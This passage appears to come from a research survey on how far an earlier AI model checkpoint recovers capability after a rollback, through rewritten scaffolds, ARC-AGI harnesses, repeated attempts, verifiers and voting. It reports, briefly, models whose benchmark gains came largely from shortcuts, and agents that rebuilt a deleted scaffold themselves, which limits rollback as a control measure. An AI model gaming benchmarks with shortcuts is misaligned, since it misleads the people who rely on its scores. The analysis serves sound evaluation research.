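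A skill file contains instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. Ding and colleagues tested SkillOpt, a method in which Opus 4.8 rewrites a skill file for another model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 46 points on both the household game and the mathematics benchmark, but shortcuts accounted for 44% of the first gain and 88% of the second. On SWE-bench Verified, another 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10.4 points with no detected shortcuts, while a newer 27-billion-parameter one gained nothing. A skill file rewritten by a later model might therefore help an older, weaker checkpoint on a task where it would not help a stronger one.

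Small changes to a model's weights can make it work less well with its scaffold. Yu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Qwen on recordings of Gemini succeeding with the evolved scaffolds. Qwen's average score then fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, although the same kind of training had helped it slightly with the base scaffold. The fine-tuning added knowledge of the tasks, but it also led Qwen to copy Gemini's way of planning without being able to carry it out. In one payroll audit, Qwen found the right result, displayed the same data 29 times and never submitted an answer.

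A rollback also changes the model's weights while the scaffold stays the same, so an earlier checkpoint could lose performance in a similar way. But Qwen still scored more than twice as high as it had with the base scaffold, so a scaffold that fits a model imperfectly need not lose most of its benefit. A new search could then adapt the scaffold to the earlier checkpoint.

### Models that damage their own scaffolds

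Self-Harness checks every edit against test scores, so its results may not mean that any model can improve its own scaffold. Xu (2026) removed that safeguard in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. Four models each started with a 49-line scaffold. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records and rewrote its scaffold freely, up to a limit on new lines. Xu's system accepted any new version that ran and met a few technical rules, whether or not it scored better.

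On held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.26 points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95. The smaller models from the same families did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.23 points.

Luna added code to delete older messages because long conversations can exceed the amount of text a model accepts. The code also deleted information that Luna still needed, including users' requests, and its runs became longer as it searched for what it had lost. Luna wrongly took the longer runs as a sign that the agent was repeating useless steps, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

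Luna scored 8.30 points higher with Codex, a scaffold built by human engineers, than with the starting scaffold, so it could use a good scaffold even though it failed to write one. Ding and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who make the same distinction between updating a scaffold and benefiting from it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a similar result from Xue and Yang, who let models design their own improvement process. A strong model did better than fixed procedures, but a medium one did worse.

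Stronger models also make such mistakes. In a later stage of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. Xu also found that the four models were free to change anything, but their edits clustered around a few kinds of mechanism. To counter this, Xu suggests keeping several versions of a scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, so that the search can follow several paths.

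Luna's failure is weak reassurance after a rollback, because a different model can edit the earlier model's scaffold. Gemini improved Qwen's scaffold, and Kimi K3 improved those of the small Qwen3.5 models. Even if a developer withdrew its own later model, a competitor's model could edit the scaffold. A simple test before accepting each edit would probably also have stopped Luna's decline.

### How far scaffolds can take fixed weights

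The clearest evidence of a limit comes from travel-planning experiments in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, which classifies failures by cause. Some agents never deliver a plan because they repeat the same tool call or run out of steps, while others finish in good time but deliver a poor plan. Scaffold edits greatly reduced the failures to deliver a plan, but poor plans remained a problem.

The benchmark scores an undelivered plan as zero, so the total score equals the proportion of plans delivered times their average quality. With its original scaffold, Qwen3.5-4B delivered 59% of its plans on the development tasks, with an average quality of 0.266, for a score of about 0.157. Delivering every plan at the same average quality would have raised the score only to 0.266. The evolved scaffold raised delivery to 88% and average quality to 0.332, for a score of 0.292. But on tasks where the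 model delivered a plan with both scaffolds, quality rose by only 0.011, so the average rose mostly because of which extra plans the model delivered.

Three weaker models gained nothing measurable from the search. The plans they delivered scored 0.13 to 0.17, so delivering more of them hardly helped. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, cut its proportion of poor plans on held-out tasks from 28% to 5%. If this pattern holds more widely, a rollback removes improvements in the quality of a model's work more reliably than improvements in its ability to finish that work.

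The limit may partly reflect the search method. The model proposing the edits received detailed counts of loops and blocked actions but no summary of why the grader had marked plans down. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* therefore attributes the limit to this search, though a first attempt to supply the missing information, in a search run for another model, brought no clear gain.

Xu's results only partly fit the same pattern. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On one unfamiliar benchmark, its score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because the new scaffold shortened search results that had been too long for the model to accept. On four others, it gained an average of only 1.58 points, which could be due to chance. But more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer, so scaffold edits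 can sometimes improve the answers themselves.

Strong models may also have little left to gain from scaffold changes on familiar work. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, and its score did not change.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a general argument for a ceiling. Suppose that every revision improves an agent's work, and that quality is measured from 0 to 1. If the work starts at 0.4, all later gains together cannot exceed 0.6, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. To turn this into a claim about frozen weights, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions:

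- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent is able to make, without any change to the weights.
- For any given weights there is a maximum quality, which the agent cannot exceed with "any scaffold the model can construct".

A frozen model can therefore keep finding new ways to improve for some time, but it will stop at or below the maximum, and only different weights could raise that maximum. A proof checker confirmed the short algebra but could not confirm either assumption, and the second assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that repeated revision by AI agents brings shrinking gains. But before AI tools existed, the amount of code that programmers changed also shrank over successive steps, so this pattern does not show that fixed weights are the cause.

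The proposed experiment would keep the model fixed, add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stopped rising, that would be evidence of a ceiling on what scaffolding can add.

The second assumption limits only the scaffolds that a model can construct itself, but a restored checkpoint can run in a scaffold that a stronger model wrote. The 503-line program for the household game is an extreme case. A model with 0.8 billion parameters could hardly have written it, yet the agent built around that model solved every practice task. So even if the argument is correct, its maximum does not limit what an earlier model can do with a later model's help.

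## Scaffold effects on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Many of the gains from automatic scaffold search came from facts or shortcuts specific to one task. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI puzzles so that neither would help much. Scaffolds have still changed scores on these puzzles more than on most other benchmarks. A few of the results come from running an older model in a newer scaffold.

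### What the puzzles ask

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and it gets two guesses. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a board of 64 by 64 cells. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

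According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles are games that require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions together. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 others, the unpublished Semi-Private set.

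These precautions have not worked completely. The foundation believes that developers have trained their models on many tasks resembling ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. Some of a later model's advantage on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore come from training on similar tasks.

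The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people, or by matching them on most levels and failing the rest. Because the ratio is squared, a modest improvement in efficiency can look like a large gain.

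### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private games. The weights were the same, but the scaffolds managed the model's memory differently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, with the cost of each full run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
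|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models. The model sees the game and can carry forward any notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also keeps the private reasoning the model produces before each reply, and it replaces older material with a summary when the conversation grows too long (compaction).

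OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness OpenAI examined in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

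The Provider Adapter's better memory also reduced token use by 49% across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses. In the 2023 survey, most techniques that leave the weights unchanged need more compute to run, but an earlier model could keep this improvement without extra compute.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every model gets the same interface. It also thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a rollback because a rollback leaves those features in place.

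The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which the gap between the two models is about 55 points, not 92.

On the Standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, a gain of about 30 points. Almost all of that improvement came with Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that Opus 4.8 had reached only 1.5% by the end of June. New weights can therefore matter a great deal even when the scaffold is fixed. Astra gained 37 points from context management alone, but this does not show that Opus 4.6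 would have gained as much from better memory.

### An earlier model with the newer context management

In July 2026, OpenAI tested one earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 25 public games. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
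|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-Private | 7.8% | not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The recovered share for a rollback from Astra to Sol is unknown, because no published run gives Sol's Semi-Private score with the new settings. On the public games, Astra cannot score above 100%, so Sol's 25-point gain closes at least 25 / (100 − 13.3), or roughly 29%, of the gap. The share could be smaller on the Semi-Private games. If the new settings multiplied Sol's score by the same factor there, Sol would score about 22% and the recovered share would be 16%.

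Filling the gap with a public score would be risky because the sets differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but the organization's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol did better on the public games.

OpenAI was already using the two settings in ChatGPT and Codex before July, and it had trained its models to work with their past reasoning available. The official test measured Sol without these settings. An evaluator who relied on the 7.8% score would therefore have underestimated what Sol could do from the start, and a rollback to Sol would have left in place the capability that the test missed. Models that predate this training might gain less from the two settings.

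François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected scaffolds built for the benchmark but allowed general features that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

With these features, successive models soon become hard to tell apart by score. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives 70.31% as the best Standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. ARC Prize's *Results*, updated in November 2026, lists 100% for GPT-6.2. That score must come from a different harness, because it is higher than the best Standard score. Going back from GPT-6.2 to GPT-6 would lower the Standard score by about 8 points but the best score by only 0.1. Both versions' best scores are at or near the maximum, so harder games might still separate them.

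### Hand-built scaffolds on familiar and unfamiliar games

Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games. It then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a scaffold that let the model write Python code to search its history of moves. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 solved all three games used for development about as efficiently as people. On a variant of a game called TR87, it scored 97.1% with the scaffold and 0.0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% either way.

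The scaffold transferred to TR87, which was not one of the three development games, but failed on another new game. This supports a weaker claim than the foundation's conclusion that gains from such scaffolds do not carry over to unfamiliar games. Opus 4.6 had an official score of only 0.50%, so its result on TR87 shows capability that the standard test missed.

Later scaffolds often have the model write its theory of a game as a program and check the program against past moves. Two papers give results for successive models in the same scaffold on the public games, which allows a rough rollback calculation. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a scaffold that combines this kind of program with a memory system. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 with VISTA, a scaffold that shows the model images of the game, and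 cites VISTA's reported perfect score with Opus 5.

| Rollback | Earlier model, official harness | Earlier model, new scaffold | Later model, new scaffold | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 50.2% | 85.1% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 59.3% | 100% | 59% |

The official scores in the table come from the Semi-Private set, so they only approximate the starting point on the public games. This makes little difference, because both earlier models would have recovered more than half the gap even if they had started at 10%. Opus 4.8 reached 77.5% when it could also write and revise its own skills and tools during a run, which would raise the share of the gap it recovered to at least 77%.

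These figures probably overstate results on new games, because scaffold designers can study the public games and repeat their runs. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, reports a perfect score for Opus 5 on all 25 public games, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* notes that the score comes from final replays after development on those games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares the company's own result with Opus 5 on the public games to the model's official 30.16% on the Semi-Private games, so the gap reflects differences in both scaffold and games.

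Wu also discarded one perfect run because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. When a control test removed the scaffold, agents rebuilt it themselves. Deleting the scaffold may therefore achieve little if an agent can write code. Astra also wrote its own tools when ARC Prize ran it with *PRO-LONG* (2026), a scaffold that keeps the full history of a game in a searchable log. For a maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements.

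The Provider Adapter result is stronger evidence than any of these public scores because the context management, which OpenAI had not built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, raised Astra's score on games that outsiders could not study.

### Land's search on ARC-AGI-2

The best-documented scaffold gain on ARC-AGI-2 comes from search. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that called the existing models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The system solved 72.9% of the Semi-Private tasks at $38.99 per task, according to results ARC Prize announced in February 2026.

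The system works in four steps:

1. It generates up to 29 answers to a task, 21 of them with GPT-5.2. Eight come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at pictures of them, and eleven from writing a program that transforms one grid into the other.
2. If the first eight answers largely agree, it skips the rest.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the answers together with the reasoning behind them, then picks its two favourites. A judge can also combine parts of several answers into a new one.
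4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

Land wanted varied answers because the most common answer to a hard task is often wrong. Prompts that prescribed how to reason made the answers more similar and lowered the score, so the final prompts contain very few instructions. On one public task, twelve candidate answers were the same wrong grid and eight were another wrong grid, but the judges chose the single correct answer.

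Judging accounted for only a small part of the result. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the public tasks, while a majority vote over the same candidates would have solved about 120. Judging made up 13% of the total cost. At least one candidate was correct for 144 grids, so a better way of choosing could have solved up to 16 more.

| System | Semi-Private score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
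| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone, at about 20 times the cost. Failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill, and a run on the public tasks cost half as much. Land's abstract also cites a score of 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro alone, but a scaffold by the company Poetiq achieved that score. Deep Think is a separate, more expensive mode of Gemini 3, so the table has no exact baseline for the Gemini model that Land used.

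The system was tuned on public tasks, but it scored only about 3 points lower on the Semi-Private ones. It also solved 94.5% of the Semi-Private tasks in the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, which Land had not used in development. The gain therefore carries over to new puzzles of the same kind. Both main results come from single runs.

The next generation of models scored higher without a scaffold than GPT-5.2 did in Land's system. ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-2 without tools or an agent program, and its November list gives 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. If OpenAI had rolled back from GPT-6.2 to GPT-5.2, users could have recovered 20 points by running the older model in Land's system. Nobody has published a score for GPT-6.2 in that system, but it would lie between 95.8% and 100% if the system did not make the model worse. The rollback would then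 have lost between 42.9 and 47.1 points, of which the system would have recovered 42% to 47%.

Some of that recovery would come from Gemini and Opus, which supplied 8 of the 29 candidates. OpenAI could not remove their contribution by rolling back its own model.

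## Many attempts and a way to choose among them

Land's system sometimes generated a correct answer but submitted a wrong one. To succeed, a system has to generate a correct answer, which depends on the models and the number of attempts, and then select it, which depends on how the system chooses. After a rollback, users can let the earlier checkpoint try as often as they can afford, and they still have any tests, judges or voting rules they used to choose among the later model's answers.

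### Coverage on a single task

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure does not change the chance of the next success. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of failing 100 times in a row, so it has about an 87% chance of solving the task at least once. Coverage, or pass@n, is the average of this second probability over a benchmark, which gives the share of tasks that at least one of n attempts solves.

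Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a probability q of at least one success, n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p):

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Someone who can check each answer as it arrives can stop at the first success, which takes 1/p attempts on average, or 10, 50 and 1,000 attempts for the three rows.

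### Why benchmarks improve more slowly

The success rate differs between tasks, and for some it is zero. Here are three invented benchmarks of 100 tasks. On each of them a model solves 2% of the tasks with one attempt:

| Success rates | Coverage, 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every task | 2% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 19.1% on 10 tasks, 0.1% on 90 | 2% | 19% | 67% | 100% |
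| 20% on 10 tasks, zero on 90 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer that has only the single-attempt score on file cannot tell which row describes its old checkpoint.

Real benchmarks tend to look like the middle row. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, n, as the formula predicts. Across the whole set, coverage improved much more slowly, following a power law, −ln(coverage) ≈ a·n^(−b), where a and b are constants. When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) is roughly the share of problems still unsolved.

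Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this law appears exactly when the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p close to zero. The more tasks there are with tiny success rates, the smaller b is. Ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share to a tenth if b is 1, but only halve it if b is 0.3.

Testing an old checkpoint for rare successes therefore takes a lot of inference compute. A task that the model fails 100 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would be easy to solve with a few hundred attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a distribution to the success rates of all tasks, including the number of tasks with no observed success, and using it to calculate coverage at larger budgets. On synthetic data, this predicted the exponent b as well as ordinary curve fitting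 did with 100 to 10,000 times as much inference compute. But the fit requires an assumption about the tasks with no successes, because the data cannot distinguish a very small p from zero.

### A weaker model that overtook stronger ones

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, July 2024) drew attention to coverage. The study ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming problems in which each fix changes a single file. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

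Even five attempts were enough to pass the stronger models when all three ran in the same scaffold:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

One DeepSeek attempt cost $0.0072, so a 90% chance of solving a problem costs about $0.82 if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and about $17 if each has a 0.1% chance. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $0.17 per attempt, those costs rise to about $19 and $391.

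All three models date from mid-2024, so this test compares weaker and stronger models rather than older and newer ones. As with the LATS result in the 2023 survey, the share of capability recovered is unknown, here because nobody gave GPT-4o or Claude 250 attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose with more attempts in many other models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Some of that 57% may be luck, because many of the answers are short and 10,000 guesses will hit some of them. Additional attempts can't recover an ability that the weights lack altogether. On the programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts.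 Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

For models in the same family, plots of coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts had similar shapes but started at different points. If the weaker of two such models needs 20 times as many attempts to reach 30% coverage, it also needs about 20 times as many to reach 60%. Rolling back from the stronger model to the weaker one would therefore multiply the attempts needed for each level of coverage by about the same factor, but the weaker model could still reach that level.

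However, these families differed in size, and a checkpoint with less training may do worse than the pattern suggests. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which some examples are inherently harder than others. In this model, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, and the exponent grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the difficulty of the task. An under-trained model therefore gains less from each tenfold increase in attempts, and the higher the target success rate, the larger the multiple of attempts it needs to match a better-trained model. Levi checked this in simulations, on images that people label inconsistently, and in a small experiment with school mathematics, but it remains a conjecture for large language models.

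### What it takes to deliver the right answer

Coverage counts a task as solved if a correct answer exists somewhere in the pile. A user needs to know which one it is. The three usual ways of choosing demand different things of the attempts:

| Way of choosing | When it delivers a correct answer | Effect of more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | At least one attempt is correct | The delivered score equals coverage and rises with it |
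| Learned judge | The judge scores a correct answer above every wrong one | The score rises at first, then levels off or falls |
| Majority vote | The correct answer is more common than any wrong one | The score levels off |

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, 100 attempts yield about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. An exact verifier finds a right answer if there is one. A vote picks the right answer only if the wrong answers are so scattered that hardly any appears twice.

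A proof checker for formal mathematics comes closest to an exact verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, although a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Brown and colleagues tested models on 130 problems written in the formal proof language Lean. With repeated attempts, the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of them than GPT-4o did with one attempt. Because the checker can pick out the correct proofs, coverage is the score that someone using the older or weaker model actually gets.

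Software tests are less reliable. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite came from applying the benchmark's hidden tests to all 250 attempts, so it is the success rate with perfect selection. A programmer with a new bug does not have the tests that accompany the eventual fix. The Stanford group later wrote that high coverage leads to a high success rate only if the system can select a correct solution. In the original study, Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, so a wrong fix could pass by chance. Results were similar without those problems.

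Occasional false passes matter more as correct answers become rarer. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among accepted programs, the correct share is:

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If f is 0.5% and the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, 80% of the accepted programs are correct. If it succeeds on 0.1%, only 17% are. More attempts make it more likely that the tests accept something, but do not improve this share. An earlier model with a lower success rate therefore needs stricter tests than its successor, as well as more attempts.

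Tests can also reject correct solutions. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one known correct solution, often because several outputs were valid and the tests accepted only one. Such errors lower measured coverage and raise the number of attempts needed.

### Learned judges

A learned judge is a model that scores answers, and best-of-n selection submits the answer with the highest score. A judge can work on tasks that have no tests, but it makes mistakes. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried choosing answers by best-of-n selection, by majority vote, and by a vote weighted by the judge's scores. Over the same range, the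 method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

A better judge could have picked the correct answer more often. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the same model had reached the right answer to easier mathematics problems. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. Correct answers therefore usually came with sound reasoning that a judge could recognise. Land's judges, which read the reasoning behind every candidate, closed about a third of the gap between a majority vote and a perfect chooser.

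More attempts can even make a poor judge's choice worse, because each new answer is another chance to produce something wrong that the judge happens to like. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, work this out for a simplified problem in which the model predicts a number and the judge scores each prediction by its distance from the judge's own estimate:

- If the judge's estimate is exactly right and the system always takes the top-scoring answer, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n² for large n.
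- If the judge is somewhat wrong, more attempts still help.
- If the judge is badly wrong, there is a best number of attempts, beyond which the error can grow. Choosing at random among the answers, with better odds for higher scores, can then work better than always taking the top one.

The benefit of extra attempts also shrinks as the task gets harder. Halder and Pehlevan found a best number of attempts in experiments too, when they tested two small language models on school mathematics and used other small models as judges. The theory concerns linear regression, so it explains how a judge can mislead a search but can't predict at what point a particular judge will do so.

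After a rollback, the earlier model may also be worse at judging its own answers. If users keep a stronger judge, they can pick out a correct answer for more of the problems that the earlier model solves in at least one attempt.

### Majority votes

Voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no tests or judge. It works if correct attempts agree and wrong ones give different answers. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) tested voting on school mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on a single graphics card. Accuracy rose from 72% with one attempt to 80% with four and 84% with eight, which equalled GPT-4o-mini. Sixteen attempts took twice the compute of eight and reached 83%.

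Gravara and colleagues conclude that common wrong answers had begun to win the vote. This can happen, but a one-point fall is too small to show it. They also report 78% for the same model on the same benchmark in another comparison, so scores vary by more than one point between runs. The result does show that the gain had stopped after eight attempts.

The limit is more visible on hard problems. AIMO 3 is a 2026 competition in which an AI system has five hours on one processor to answer 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports on an entry that used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model made up to eight attempts at each problem, with access to Python, and the system chose an answer by a vote that gave slightly more weight to confident answers. Over 21 runs, it solved an average of 39.3 problems and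 at most 42.

Nitarach then tried to make the attempts more varied so that they would share fewer errors. Nitarach prompted the model to start with small cases in some attempts, and to work backwards or classify the problem first in others. Mixtures of these prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. Using a single alternative prompt for all eight attempts gave scores of 36 to 39. A prompt to write code first scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, gave scores of 37 to 40.

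None of these changes reliably beat plain voting. Nitarach argues that more variety makes results worse, but most settings were run only once, and ordinary runs scored anywhere from 34 to 42. The paper also claims to show that the errors were already uncorrelated, which would leave varied prompts nothing to fix, but its formula can't show this. The formula compares the attempts at a problem with their own average, which always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the model does.

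The model made a larger difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with eight attempts, compared with 28.3 with three attempts. If the smaller model represents an earlier one, and the change from three votes to eight represents a newer way of choosing, the recovered share is (31.0 − 28.3) / (39.3 − 28.3), or about 25%, though the runs vary too much for a precise figure. With 32 attempts, gpt-oss-20b scored only 26 in a single run. Nitarach attributes the fall to the time limit, which left less time for each attempt.

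According to the organisers, gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts and about 49 in 100 attempts. These totals are six and ten problems above the voting system's average. Some of the difference comes from the larger number of attempts. Contestants cannot use an exact verifier to gain the rest, because each problem has a single numerical answer that only the organisers know.

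### Copies of one model fail together

Adding attempts to a vote helps less when they contain the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N attempts are worth about N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured such shared failures on 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. They used 30 agents from one model family, half running Claude Sonnet and half the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model ran five times with each of three kinds of feedback on its earlier tries. An agent counted as solving a problem if its code passed at least 60% of the tests. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 problems (42%), including some that no agent solved, so a majority vote would not have recovered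 the solution to those 23.

The vote was hypothetical, calculated from the agents' pass and fail records. This calculation may underestimate voting on questions with short answers, where a correct answer can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting on code is difficult because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The result also depends on the mix of models. Haiku solved fewer than half the problems, and where all 15 Haiku agents failed, the Sonnet agents could not win a majority even if they all succeeded. An exact verifier would have needed only one success on those problems.

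All the agents ran at a low temperature, which makes their work more alike, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test models from different companies. Combining such models might reduce shared failures, but then, as with Land's system, a rollback by one developer would leave part of the capability in place.

### Where a rolled-back model recovers most

The way of choosing can decide whether many attempts narrow the gap between two models or widen it. Suppose a later model solves a task on 40% of attempts and an earlier one on 2%, and that each model gives its most common wrong answer 10% of the time:

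| | One attempt | 100 attempts, exact verifier | 100 attempts, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 2% | 87% | about 1% |
| Later model | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovered share | | 86% | about −1% |

Relative to the earlier model's score with one attempt, using an exact verifier to choose among many attempts restores most of the capability that the rollback removed. Choosing by vote makes the later model almost perfect, but the earlier model does slightly worse than with one attempt because its most common wrong answer gets the most votes.

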